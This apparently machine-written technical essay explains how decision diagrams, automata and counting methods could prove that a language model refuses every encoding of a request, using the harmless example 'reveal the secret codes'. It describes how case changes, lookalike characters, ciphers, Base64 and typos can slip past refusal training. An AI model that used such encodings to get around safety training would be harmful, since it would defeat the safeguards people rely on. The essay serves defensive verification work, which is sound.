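# Decision diagrams of input sets for checking that a language model refuses every encoding of a request

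## The guarantee sought and the terms it is stated in

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests. The same request can be written in many forms, such as capitals, mixed case, lookalike characters from other alphabets, or a simple cipher. A full sentence has too many forms to test one by one. But the set of forms is often very regular, and a decision diagram, a graph that stores the parts shared by many strings only once, can hold millions of strings in a few dozen nodes. The question is whether the diagram can also reduce the work of checking, so that someone could prove for the whole set at once that the model refuses every member.

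Safety training does not fully carry over from the usual form of a request to other forms. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in a standard form and four others. Depending on the model, between 5 and 13 per cent of the requests received a safe answer in the standard form but an unsafe answer in at least one of the others.

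A harmless sentence can stand in for such a request. For example, "reveal the secret codes" has 20 letters and 3 spaces. If each letter may be upper or lower case, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways to write it, including "REVEAL THE SECRET CODES" and "rEveal the seCret codes". Running a small model on all of them is feasible, so brute force can confirm or refute the conclusions of a cleverer method. A sentence of 60 letters has 2^60 such forms, more than a billion billion, which is too many to test one by one.

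### From a text to a response

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice the units are tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 items. A program called a tokeniser splits the string into tokens before the model processes it. Changing the case of one letter can change how the string is split and how many tokens it has. Most strings can be split in several ways. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution", which may be a single token but can also be split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution", or into ten separate letters. The canonical tokenisation is the one the standard tokeniser outputs.

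A forward pass is one run of the model on a token sequence $t_1 \dots t_n$, which yields a probability $P(t \mid t_1 \dots t_n)$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary. To produce a response, the software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a special end token or the response reaches a preset length. A response of 100 tokens therefore takes about 100 forward passes. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), whose program *BEAVER* computes guarantees about a model's responses, measure the computation needed for verification in forward passes, because their number does not depend on the hardware.

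Inside the model, each token position carries a list of numbers, a vector, which the model recomputes layer by layer. The mixing of information between positions happens in a step called attention. In its simplest form, the output at position $i$ is a weighted sum

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

of the vectors $x_j$ at that position and the ones before it, with larger weights $\alpha_{ij}$ where two vectors are more alike. The condition $j \le i$ is what makes the attention causal. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) put it in an earlier draft of their textbook, the model has access at position $i$ to all prior tokens "but no tokens after i". Since this holds in every layer, a change to the fifth token leaves everything computed at the first four exactly as it was. From the fifth position onwards, all of it may change.

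Serving software exploits this with a prefix cache. For every token it has processed, the model keeps two vectors per attention layer and head, the key and the value, which later positions need for their weighted sums. If a new input begins with the same tokens as an old one, the software loads the stored vectors and computes only the rest, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) points out that the matching compares token identifiers, not meaning. According to *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025), the stored entries of two inputs are identical only up to the first token where the inputs differ. Two encodings of one request can therefore share cached entries only for the opening tokens they have in common.

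In the running example, "reveal the secret codes" and "reveal the secret CODES" can share the work on their first three words. "REVEAL the secret codes" ends in the same three words as the first string but can't share the work on them, because its first word is different and every later vector depends on that word. A decision diagram stores both common beginnings and common endings once, whereas the prefix cache shares only common beginnings. Memory also limits the cache. Anwar and Keshvadi calculate that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, needs 128 KiB of cache per token. At only four tokens per string, separate entries for all 1,048,576 strings would take up 512 GiB. The graphics card in their experiments had 24 GB, and the model itself used two thirds of that.

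### The universal claim

The *request* is the plain text whose meaning the model should refuse, in this example "reveal the secret codes". An *encoding* is a particular string or token sequence that expresses the request. An *encoding family* $D$ is a finite set of encodings of one request, given by an exact rule. In the example, the rule is "each of the 20 letters in either case, spaces unchanged". The rule determines whether a string belongs to the family, so nobody has to judge whether the string is still legible.

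The *refusal test* $R$ is a fixed, deterministic procedure that takes a complete response and returns 1 if the response counts as a refusal and 0 if it does not. Wadhwa and colleagues call a procedure of this type an oracle. Theirs can be anything from a search for certain phrases to a trained classifier or a second language model, provided the response alone determines the verdict. They acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so a proof can only hold relative to the chosen test. If the test mistakes an evasive but compliant answer for a refusal, the theorem will also treat that answer as a refusal.

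Now write $M(x)$ for the response to the encoding $x$. Chat services put a system prompt, a fixed text of general instructions, in front of whatever the user types, and the response depends on that text too. $M$ therefore stands for the weights of the model together with a particular system prompt, a rule for picking tokens and a maximum length of response. Change any of these and the proof has to start afresh. The universal claim is

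$$\forall x \in D:\quad R(M(x)) = 1,$$

in words: for every encoding in the family, the response passes the refusal test. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, write the verification problem for language models in just this form, with $R$ standing for any property of the output. A proof of the claim is a universal guarantee. A single encoding whose response fails the test refutes it.

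### One response per input, or a distribution

The notation $M(x)$ assumes that an input has only one response. This holds under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable token. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, explains that the same model and context then always produce the same string. Most services instead sample each token at random according to its probability, after a parameter called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. In the chapter's example, the most likely of four words has probability 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

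Under plain sampling the universal claim as written is almost bound to be false. The last step of the model gives every token some probability above zero, so some response that is not a refusal is always possible, if only barely. A usable claim has to set a threshold. The probability of one particular response $s = s_1 \dots s_m$ is the product of its steps, and the probability that the response to $x$ passes the test is the sum over all responses that pass:

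$$P(x) = \sum_{s:\,R(s)=1}\ \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(s_i \mid x\, s_1 \dots s_{i-1}).$$

The claim then becomes $P(x) \ge \theta$ for every $x$ in $D$, with $\theta$ set at, say, 0.999. There are far too many responses to add up their probabilities one by one, so a verifier instead computes a sound lower bound, which may be well below $P(x)$ but is never above it. A lower bound of 0.9995 is enough to prove the claim for that $x$ without computing $P(x)$ exactly.

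Greedy decoding is the simpler setting, but real systems are less deterministic than they are in theory. Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different tokens depending on which other prompts the machine processes alongside it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding: computers add long lists of numbers in an order that varies with the size of the batch, which changes the last digits of the result and can change which token is chosen when the top two are nearly tied. The prefix cache has a similar effect, although a cached vector and a recomputed one should in theory be the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that switching the cache on changed the generated text for 30 to 52 per cent of prompts across three families of models.

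This nondeterminism affects refusal less than exact wording. When Zhou and colleagues sent each request five times in its standard form at temperature zero, 98 per cent of the repeats from DeepSeek-V3 differed in wording, but the verdict of safe or unsafe did not change for any of the 370 requests, with that model or with GPT-4o-mini. This is reassuring for a benchmark but not enough for a proof, since a family of a million encodings may well contain a few where the model is nearly tied between refusing and complying. Enforcing determinism is a cleaner remedy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the serving engine SGLang that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch, with an average slowdown of about 34 per cent, and that still works with the prefix cache. With such a mode, "the response to $x$" has a definite meaning,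 and a universal guarantee covers the model as that engine runs it, since an engine that adds in a different order is strictly a different $M$.

### Bounded and statistical claims

Many published guarantees are weaker than a universal one over the family of interest, and it is easy to take one for the other.

A bounded claim covers only the strings within a fixed length or a fixed number of changes from a starting point. Such claims are attractive because a computer can check every member of a small set. For example, someone might prove that the model refuses "reveal the secret codes" with at most two letters in upper case. The proof would cover all 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 such strings, but not the version entirely in capitals, which is 20 changes away. For tokenisations, Steger and colleagues describe a neighbourhood of the same type, made up of all the ways of cutting a string that lie within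 a small edit distance of a given one. Their number grows at most with the square of the token count, while the number of all tokenisations grows exponentially with the length of the string.

A bound on length alone makes the set too large. With 26 small letters, 26 capitals and the space, there are 53^23, or about 4.6 × 10^39, strings of 23 characters. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and some are requests that the model ought to answer, so it should not refuse them all. A length bound suits properties that should hold for any input, such as never printing a certain password. For refusal, the set has to depend on the meaning of the request, so the family needs its own rule.

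A statistical claim bounds the share of the family that fails, at a stated confidence, instead of asserting that the model refuses every string. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 of the 1,048,576 strings at random and the model refuses all of them. If a share $p$ of the family fails, the chance of seeing no failure is about $(1-p)^{1000}$, which drops below 5 per cent once $p$ exceeds 0.3 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 3,100 strings in the family fail. Wadhwa and colleagues combine this reasoning with sound bounds for each sampled prompt. For every task and model they examined, they conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of a certain distribution of prompts are risky, meaning that the probability of an acceptable response falls below a threshold.

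A claim of this type may be enough for estimating how often ordinary users will meet a failure. It is much less useful against someone who is looking for the failure. If exactly one of the 1,048,576 strings gets through, a random sample of 1,000 has about a one in a thousand chance of including it. To catch that string with 95 per cent probability, the tester would have to run about 996,000 strings, which saves little over running them all.

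### Why a list of examples cannot settle the claim

A chosen list of test strings does no better than a random one. Even if a tester has run every string in the family except one and seen only refusals, the model could still comply with the last string. Agarwal and colleagues state the general result that a sound verifier that can only submit inputs and observe outputs needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the size of $D$. That many queries is infeasible when $D$ contains all strings up to even a modest length over a realistic vocabulary.

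They conclude that practical verification needs a domain with enough structure to be captured by a finite description, rather than a bare list of token sequences. The encoding families considered here have such structure. But a short description of $D$ does not by itself reduce the number of queries. The argument about the last untested string applies equally to a list of a million lines and a one-line rule, because it depends on what the model might do, not on how the inputs are stored. A proof with fewer queries has to use some fact about the inside of the model that relates its behaviour on one string to its behaviour on another. One such fact is that under causal attention, whatever the weights, two token sequences with the same beginning give the same vectors at every position of that beginning in exact arithmetic.

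## Compiling a set of strings into a decision diagram

The rule "each of the 20 letters in either case, spaces unchanged" fits on one line, but a program can't easily use an English sentence to count the strings the rule allows, draw one at random or combine the rule with another. A tester needs the set in a form that supports these operations without listing every string. Decision diagrams are one such form, and they became popular in the design of computer circuits, where the inputs are strings of zeros and ones.

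### Binary diagrams, multi-valued diagrams and automata

*Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (Bryant, 1986) introduced the standard binary decision diagram (BDD). A BDD represents a Boolean function $f(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, whose arguments and result are each 0 or 1. Such a function also describes the set of inputs for which its result is 1. The diagram starts at a single root node, and each inner node is labeled with the number of one argument and has two outgoing edges, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. To evaluate the function, one starts at the root and follows the edge that matches the argument's value at each node until reaching an end node marked with the result, 0 or 1. The numbers increase along every path, so all paths read the arguments in the same order, though a path may skip some.

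Two simplifications keep the diagram small. If both edges of a node lead to the same place, that argument makes no difference there and the node can be removed. If two nodes have identical graphs below them, they can be merged. Bryant proved that when neither simplification applies, the diagram is the smallest for that function and order of arguments, and the only one of its size. Two differently worded rules that describe the same set therefore lead to the same diagram.

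A BDD can store text if each character is written in bits. In the common eight-bit code, the upper- and lower-case forms of a letter differ in exactly one bit. "reveal the secret codes" has 23 characters, or 184 bits. The BDD for all its upper- and lower-case forms skips the 20 bits that set the case and has one node for each of the other 164, plus two end nodes, for a total of 166.

A multi-valued decision diagram (MDD) doesn't need characters to be encoded as bits, because a node can have one edge for every character allowed next. In the form that *Decision Diagrams for Discrete Optimization* (Castro, Cire and Beck, 2022) describes as the most common in discrete optimization, the nodes lie in layers, with one layer of edges for each position in the string. Every path from the root to the single end node spells one member of the set. This form has no end node for non-members and no edges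 that skip a position. *Compiling CSPs* (2012), which compares diagrams for constraint problems, found that ordered MDDs have similar capabilities to ordered BDDs.

Linguists arrived at nearly the same structure, the acyclic finite automaton. A finite automaton reads a string one character at a time, moving from state to state, and accepts the string if it stops in a final state. If its states form no cycle, it accepts only finitely many strings. *Incremental Construction of Minimal Acyclic Finite-State Automata* (Daciuk, Mihov and colleagues, 2000) uses such automata to store dictionaries. Because words differ in length, a final state may have outgoing edges, as the one reached by "code" does if "codes" is also in the dictionary. When all strings have the same length, the smallest acyclic automaton and the smallest layered MDD are the same graph. The tester can fit strings of different lengths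 into an MDD by padding the shorter ones with a blank symbol.

A tester can also start from an automaton with cycles. *A Circus of Circuits* (Amarilli, Arenas and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn an automaton over zeros and ones into an ordered BDD for the strings of a chosen length $n$. The construction makes one node for each pair of position and state, and takes time proportional to $n$ times the size of the automaton. A tester can therefore write a rule such as "no two capitals in a row" once, for strings of any length, and then build a diagram from it for the length of each request.

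### Merging prefixes

The obvious way to store a set of strings is a trie, a tree in which strings with the same beginning share the path for that beginning. For the running example, the trie has two nodes after the first letter, four after the second and 1,048,576 after the last, for a total of 2,130,495. Most of these nodes are repetition, since the same continuations can follow "reveal" and "REVEAL".

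To remove the repetition, consider for each prefix $u$ the set of endings that complete it to a member of the family $D$:

$$E(u) = \{\, w : uw \in D \,\}.$$

Daciuk and colleagues call this the right language of the state that $u$ leads to. Two prefixes $u$ and $v$ of the same length can share a node exactly when $E(u) = E(v)$. If the sets differ, some ending $w$ completes one prefix but not the other, say $u$ but not $v$. A shared node would then either let in $vw$, which does not belong, or lose $uw$, which does. If the sets are equal, nothing later in the string can tell the prefixes apart. The number of nodes at depth $d$ in the smallest layered diagram is therefore the number of distinct sets of endings,

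$$N_d = \bigl|\{\, E(u) : u \text{ is the first } d \text{ characters of a member of } D \,\}\bigr|.$$

In the running example, construction starts at the root, which stands for the empty prefix. The first character may be "r" or "R". Both allow the same 2^19 endings, so both edges from the root lead to one node. The second character gives four prefixes, "re", "rE", "Re" and "RE", which also have the same endings and share one node. This continues to the last letter, with a single edge wherever there is a space. The finished diagram has 24 nodes, one for each depth from 0 to 23, and 20 × 2 + 3 = 43 edges. Each of its 1,048,576 paths from the root to the final node spells one member of the family.

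A program cannot compare huge sets of endings directly, but it can find nodes with the same endings by working backwards from the ends of the strings, so that the later nodes are already merged when it reaches an earlier one. Two nodes then have the same endings if both or neither are final and their outgoing edges carry the same characters to the same nodes. Daciuk and colleagues apply this test while reading a list of strings in alphabetical order. After each new string, the program merges those parts of the previous one that no later string can change, so the full trie never has to fit into memory. The running time still grows with the total number of characters in the list, which is about 24 million here and far too large to process for a sentence of 60 letters.

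For large families, the program has to start from the rule instead of a list of strings. Castro and colleagues describe a method that builds the diagram from the root, one layer at a time. It labels each node with a state, which summarizes everything about the prefix that still matters, and sends prefixes with the same state to the same node. In the running example, only the prefix's length matters, so each layer has one state.

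A stricter rule needs more states. In the version with at most two capitals, which has 211 members, the state is now the number of capitals so far. This gives one node at the start, two after the first letter, three at every depth from 2 to 22, and one end node, for a total of 67. After 22 characters only the final "s" remains, and prefixes with no capitals or one capital can both end in either "s" or "S". Because these two nodes allow the same endings, a last backward pass merges them, which leaves 66 nodes.

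The set of 211 strings thus needs a larger diagram than the set of 1,048,576 strings that contains it, because a diagram's size depends on how many different sets of endings can follow its prefixes.

### Counting and sampling

The number of strings in a diagram follows from a single pass from the end backwards. Let $C(v)$ be the number of paths from node $v$ to the end. Then

$$C(\text{end}) = 1, \qquad C(u) = \sum_{u \to v} C(v),$$

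where the sum runs over the edges leaving $u$, so that two edges to the same node count twice. In the running example, the count doubles at each letter and stays the same at each space, until it reaches 2^20 at the root. With at most two capitals, a small "r" leaves 19 letters and two capitals to spend, which makes 1 + 19 + 171 = 191 endings. A capital "R" leaves one capital to spend and 1 + 19 = 20 endings. The root therefore has the count 211.

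Amarilli and colleagues point out that a plain sum counts the inputs correctly only if every path reads every position. In a BDD, each variable that an edge skips doubles the number of inputs counted through that edge. Bryant's original counting formula had one factor of two too many on each edge, an error that Adnan Darwiche noticed in 2001.

The counts also make it possible to draw a string so that every member has the same chance. Starting at the root, the program chooses the edge from $u$ to $v$ with probability $C(v)/C(u)$. Along a path each numerator cancels with the next denominator, which leaves

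$$\frac{C(v_1)}{C(\text{root})} \cdot \frac{C(v_2)}{C(v_1)} \cdots \frac{C(\text{end})}{C(v_{n-1})} = \frac{1}{|D|}.$$

If strings are drawn uniformly from the family with at most two capitals, 20 in 211, or about 9 per cent, should begin with "R". A program that tossed a fair coin at each node with two edges would begin half of its strings with "R". A confidence statement about the share of the family that fails, as in the example of 1,000 random strings, assumes uniform draws, so it would be wrong for this program's strings. A draw that uses the counts takes 23 choices, and a draw for a sentence of 60 letters takes only about three times as many.

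### What the operations cost

The table gives the approximate number of steps for the main operations, where $n$ is the length of the strings and $e$ the number of edges. In the running example, $n = 23$ and $e = 43$.

| Operation | Method | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a string is a member | follow one edge per character | $n$ |
| Count the members | one backward pass | $e$ |
| Draw a random member | walk forwards, using the counts | $n$, after one count |
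| List all members | follow every path | $n \times \lvert D\rvert$ |
| Intersect or unite two sets | walk both diagrams together | at most the product of their sizes |
| Find the best member under additive scores | one backward pass | $e$ |

For an intersection or union, Bryant's procedure starts at the two roots and follows the same character in both diagrams to a new pair of nodes. An intersection keeps an edge only if both diagrams have it, while a union keeps it if either does. A table stores the result for each pair, so the program handles each pair only once, and the number of pairs is at most the product of the two diagrams' sizes. Bryant constructs two functions whose union needs half that many nodes.

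The last row of the table applies when each edge $a$ has a score $\ell_a$ of its own and the score of a string is the sum along its path. The best score $B$ then follows from a recurrence much like the one for counting, with a maximum in place of the sum:

$$B(\text{end}) = 0, \qquad B(u) = \max_{a:\,u \to v} \bigl(\ell_a + B(v)\bigr).$$

Castro and colleagues illustrate this with a packing problem. Four items have weights 7, 5, 4 and 1 and values 4, 2, 5 and 1, and the total weight can be at most 8. A string of four digits records which items are packed, with 1 for packed and 0 for left out. Eight of the 16 strings respect the limit. Path length in their diagram is total value, and the longest path is 0011, with a value of 6.

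The recurrence is exact only when the score of an edge does not depend on the path that led to it. In a language model, the effect of a character depends on all the text before it, so the recurrence is not guaranteed to find the encoding that the model is most likely to answer. It is exact for simpler quantities, such as the number of changes from the standard form.

#### The knowledge compilation map

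Decision diagrams are one of many forms that take work to build but make later queries faster. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) compare more than a dozen such forms for Boolean functions by how compact they are and which operations they support in polynomial time. An operation runs in polynomial time if its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the representation.

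A plain list of members is at one extreme. It makes every question about the set easy to answer but takes up the most space. DNNF circuits are at the other extreme. They are built from "and" and "or", and the parts joined by an "and" share no variables. They can be far smaller than a BDD, but no method can count their members in polynomial time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. If the alternatives under each "or" also exclude one another, counting becomes easy, but nobody knows a polynomial-time test of whether two such circuits represent the same set.

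Ordered BDDs with one fixed order of variables are close to the plain list on this scale. They are the least compact of the diagrams on the map, but support all eight types of question that Darwiche and Marquis consider, including counting, equality and containment. Containment is useful for verification because a tester with a proof for one family can quickly compare diagrams to see whether the proof already covers another. If two BDDs have different orders, however, the tester can't check containment or compute their intersection in polynomial time unless P = NP, so all the rules for a request should be compiled in the same order.

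Even with a fixed order, some operations remain slow. Intersecting two diagrams is fast, but each further intersection can multiply the size again, and Darwiche and Marquis show that no polynomial-time method exists for an unlimited number of rules. Removing many variables at once can also be slow, and is needed when a rule involves a choice that does not appear in the string, such as which of several alphabets the writer used. Nakamura, Nishino and Denzumi (2024) report in *Single Family Algebra Operation on BDDs and ZDDs Leads To Exponential Blow-Up* that operations beyond basic ones such as union and intersection can make a diagram exponentially larger in a single step.

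Circuit designers have nevertheless used diagrams to check every input at once. Bryant verified an arithmetic unit for 64-bit numbers, with about 2.2 × 10^40 possible inputs, in 96 minutes on a 1980s computer. The largest diagram had 2,897 nodes. The check was fast because the circuit's outputs had small diagrams, which the program could compare directly with the specification. The compactness of the input set does not explain the speed, since the set of all inputs is trivial to describe. The method fails for integer multiplication, where Bryant proved that at least one output of the circuit needs a diagram that grows exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the inputs.

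### The order of the variables

The same rule can have a small or a large diagram depending on which position comes first. Bryant's example works with the word "secret". Let $x_i$ be 1 if its $i$-th letter is a capital, and compare two rules:

$$x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_1x_4 + x_2x_5 + x_3x_6,$$

where a product means "and" and a sum means "or". The first rule accepts a string if "se", "cr" or "et" is entirely in capitals. The second pairs the letters differently, "s" with "r", the first "e" with the second, and "c" with "t". Each rule accepts 37 of the 64 strings. Read from left to right, the first has a BDD with 8 nodes and the second one with 16.

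The second diagram is larger because more of the prefix still matters under its rule. Halfway through the word, the first rule depends only on whether a complete pair has already occurred and whether the last letter was a capital. Under the second rule, none of the three letters read so far has met its partner, and each of their eight possible patterns leads to a different set of endings. With $n$ pairs, the first diagram has $2n + 2$ nodes and the second has $2^{n+1}$, so for 20 pairs the first has 42 and the second more than two million. For three pairs, reading the letters in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6 shrinks the second diagram to 8 nodes as well.

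Finding the best variable order is hard, although in Bryant's experience someone who knows the subject can usually pick a good one. Language models limit the choice further, because the model processes text from left to right and a prefix cache can only reuse computation for shared beginnings. A diagram in another order still gives correct counts and samples, but its paths no longer match the model's left-to-right processing.

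### Diagrams of limited width

Some sets have no small exact diagram. This is usually the case in optimisation, where the set consists of the possible solutions to a problem. The common remedy is an approximate diagram of limited size, which van Hoeve's *An Introduction to Decision Diagrams for Optimization* presents as the way to handle larger problems. The program sets a maximum width $W$, the largest number of nodes allowed in a layer, and merges or discards nodes whenever a layer exceeds it.

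Merging nodes that allow different continuations gives a *relaxed* diagram. The merged node must allow every continuation that any of the original nodes allowed, so the diagram represents a superset of the family, which keeps every member but may include strings that do not belong. Discarding nodes gives a *restricted* diagram, which represents a subset because every remaining path is a member but some members are missing.

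The rule of at most two capitals needs three nodes in most layers. Suppose that each layer can have only two. One restricted diagram keeps only the nodes for no capitals and one capital, and contains 21 of the 211 permitted strings. For a relaxed diagram, the program might merge the nodes for one and two capitals and count both as one capital, so that another capital is always allowed. If it repeats this merge in each later layer, the diagram contains all 1,048,576 forms of the sentence, almost 5,000 times as many as the rule permits.

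Suppose a verifier could check a model on every string in one of these diagrams. If the model passes the refusal test on every string in the relaxed diagram, it also passes on every member of the family, so the universal claim holds. If it fails on a string, the tester has to check whether the original rule includes that string. If the string is a member, the claim is false. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the tester can split some of the merged nodes and try again. With a restricted diagram, any failure refutes the claim, because every string in the diagram is a member. Passing on every string proves the claim only for those strings, not for the discarded ones.

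How useful a relaxed diagram is for checking refusal depends on which strings the merging adds. In the example above, the extra strings are further forms of the same request, which the model should refuse anyway, so the check could realistically pass. If the family instead contained the request in two substitution alphabets and the program merged a node from each, the diagram would include strings that change alphabet halfway through. Many of these would be meaningless, so the model would not need to refuse them, but the check would fail if it didn't.

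A larger width reduces the error but takes more computation. *Improved Peel-and-Bound* (2023) describes how, in optimisation problems, the best scores in the relaxed and restricted diagrams both approach the true optimum as the width approaches that of the exact diagram, while the number of operations grows. However, Castro and colleagues note that two diagrams of equal size can give very different bounds, depending on which nodes the program merges, and that how to build one with tight bounds is still an open question.

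## Which encoding families have small diagrams

A diagram needs one node for each different set of endings that can follow a prefix of a given length. A tester can therefore estimate the size of the diagram for any encoding family by asking how much the first part of a string limits the rest.

### Independent choices and typing errors

The easiest families are those in which each position has its own list of permitted characters. Earlier choices then don't affect which characters can come later, so the diagram needs only one node per depth, and extra options add only edges. If each of the 20 letters in "reveal the secret codes" can be upper or lower case, the family has about a million strings, and its diagram has 24 nodes and 43 edges. Also allowing three lookalikes from other alphabets for each letter increases the family to 5^20 strings, about 95 trillion, but the diagram still has 24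 nodes and now has 103 edges. A request twice as long needs about twice as many nodes.

Typing errors are harder, because an extra or missing character shifts everything after it. They are usually measured by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. *Towards Differential Privacy for Symbolic Systems* (2018) gives a simple automaton that accepts all strings within $k$ edits of a text. Each state is a pair $(i, e)$, where $i$ is the number of characters of the original text processed so far and $e$ is the number of edits used. Reading the expected character leads to $(i+1, e)$. Any other character counts either as a substitution, which leads to $(i+1, e+1)$, or as an insertion, which leads to $(i, e+1)$. A deletion leads to $(i+1, e+1)$ without reading a character. For a text of $n$ characters, the automaton has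 $(n+1)(k+1)$ states, or 72 for the running example with two edits.

However, the same string can take several paths through this automaton, so counting paths would count many strings more than once. The tester needs a deterministic version, in which each string has only one path. Making an automaton deterministic can increase its size exponentially, but Schulz and Mihov's *Fast String Correction with Levenshtein-Automata* proves that, for any fixed $k$, the time and memory needed to build the deterministic version of this automaton grow only linearly with the length of the text.

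The reason is that $k$ edits can shift the text by at most $k$ places. After $j$ characters of the new string, only the $2k+1$ positions $i$ from $j-k$ to $j+k$ in the original are still possible. For each of them, all that matters is the smallest number of edits that leads there. This number is at least $|i-j|$, and anything above $k$ is a failure, which leaves $k - |i-j| + 2$ possibilities. The number of nodes at depth $j$ is therefore at most

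$$N_j \le \prod_{d=-k}^{k} (k - |d| + 2) = (k+1)!\,(k+2)!,$$

which is 12 for one edit, 144 for two and 2,880 for three, whatever the length of the text. The actual numbers are lower, but they also grow quickly. *simpler and faster levenshtein automata* (2016), a guide for programmers, advises against building tables of the states for large distances.

With an alphabet of 26 lowercase letters and the space, 1,247 strings are within one edit of the running example, and their diagram has at most 25 × 12 = 300 nodes. One of these strings, "repeal the secret codes", is a different request that the model may have no reason to refuse. The tester can find such cases by walking through the automaton and a dictionary together, as Schulz and Mihov do to correct spelling. With a dictionary of 870,000 Bulgarian words and one permitted edit, their program took about 0.4 milliseconds per word on a Pentium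 III, a processor from around 2000. The tester can then subtract the unwanted strings from the family. Nakamura and colleagues list set difference among the few operations that always take polynomial time.

### A language for writing the rules

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, introduced a small language for stating rules of this type exactly. A specification is a list

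$$S = \{(T_1, \delta_1), \dots, (T_m, \delta_m)\}, \qquad T_i = (\varphi_i, f_i),$$

where the pattern $\varphi_i$ picks out the pieces of text that may change, the function $f_i$ gives their permitted replacements, and $\delta_i$ is the largest number of times that the change may occur. The changed pieces must not overlap. One of their examples deletes common words such as "are" and "at". Applied at most once to "They are at school", it gives the original sentence, "They at school" and "They are school". With $\delta = 2$ the set also contains "They school". The upper- and lower-case forms of the running example need only one transformation, from a small letter to its capital, with $\delta = 20$. Setting $\delta = 2$ gives the 211 strings with at most two capitals.

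Zhang and colleagues used the language to train and test text classifiers. Where they could, they checked a classifier by running it on every string in the set. This is feasible for a text of 56 words, where deleting up to four common words and replacing up to two others with synonyms gives at most 68,002 strings. For a text of 300 characters, deleting up to four characters and replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard gives 20,252,321,116 strings, which is too many to run. An automaton for the larger set needs only one state for each combination of position, number of deletions and number of replacements, or 301 × 5 × 2 = 3,010 states before it is made deterministic.

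Zhang and colleagues' results also show that a search for failures can miss many of them. An ordinary classifier of film reviews correctly classified 77 per cent of the unchanged reviews. HotFlip, a program that uses the model's gradients to look for damaging changes, could swap one pair of letters and replace one letter in each review. The classifier still got 36.5 per cent of the reviews right. When Zhang and colleagues tested every permitted variant, it got all variants right for only 23 per cent of the reviews. HotFlip had therefore missed an existing failure for more than one review in eight.

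### Ciphers and Base64

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. With a shift of one, the running example becomes "sfwfbm uif tfdsfu dpeft". There are 26 possible shifts, including zero. The first letter determines the shift, and therefore every later letter, so the diagram has 26 parallel paths from the first letter to the last and 26 × 22 + 2 = 574 nodes. This is about 24 times as many as for the million forms in mixed case, even though the family has only 26 members. But the size grows only linearly with the length of the text, and a free choice of case adds edges without adding nodes, so the same 574 nodes can hold all 27,262,976 combinations of shift and case.

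Base64, a standard way to write data in 64 printable characters, doesn't encode text one letter at a time, because each letter of ordinary English text takes eight bits and each Base64 character stands for six. A program can describe the conversion as a transducer, which Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2023) define in *Validating Large Language Models with RELM* as an automaton that also has an output on each edge, so it maps one set of strings to another.

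The Base64 transducer works in cycles of three letters:

- From the first letter it writes one character and carries over two bits, which can have 4 values.
- With the second letter it has ten bits, writes one character and carries over four bits, which can have 16 values.
- With the third letter it has twelve bits, writes two characters and carries over nothing.

This makes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 states, plus a few steps at the end that pad an incomplete group. "rev" becomes "cmV2" and "rEv" becomes "ckV2".

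The carried bits hardly matter for the mixed-case family, although in principle they could make the diagram up to 21 times larger. A capital letter differs from its small form only in the third of its eight bits, and the transducer carries over only the last two or the last four. No Base64 character therefore depends on the case of more than one letter, so the choices of case stay independent. The Base64 versions of all 1,048,576 strings have 32 characters each, and their diagram has 33 nodes.

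### Fewer strings, larger diagram

Now suppose every letter must keep the same case throughout the sentence, so a writer who begins with a capital "R" must also write "secRet". The request "reveal the secret codes" contains 11 different letters, so only 2^11 = 2,048 of the 1,048,576 strings remain, but the diagram grows from 24 nodes to 186.

The first occurrence of a letter now fixes the case of later ones, so if "r" has appeared as a capital, the "r" in "secret" must be a capital too. Two prefixes can share a node only if they agree on the case of every letter that occurs again later. If $a_d$ is the number of different letters that occur both within the first $d$ characters and after them, the diagram needs exactly $2^{a_d}$ nodes at depth $d$. Letters that occur only once, such as "v" and "a", do not increase this number.

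| Depth | Letters that will recur | Nodes at each depth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | r | 2 | 2 |
| 2–7 | r, e | 4 | 24 |
| 8–11 | r, e, t | 8 | 32 |
| 12–13 | r, e, t, s | 16 | 32 |
| 14 | r, e, t, s, c | 32 | 32 |
| 15–16 | e, t, s, c | 16 | 32 |
| 17–18 | e, s, c | 8 | 16 |
| 19–21 | e, s | 4 | 12 |
| 22 | s | 2 | 2 |
| 23 | none | 1 | 1 |

The peak comes after the first "c" in "secret", when five letters have yet to recur. As with Bryant's rule that pairs distant letters of "secret", the diagram has to keep track of each choice until the matching letter appears. Reading all copies of a letter one after another would shrink the diagram from 186 nodes to 33, but a language model processes text from left to right.

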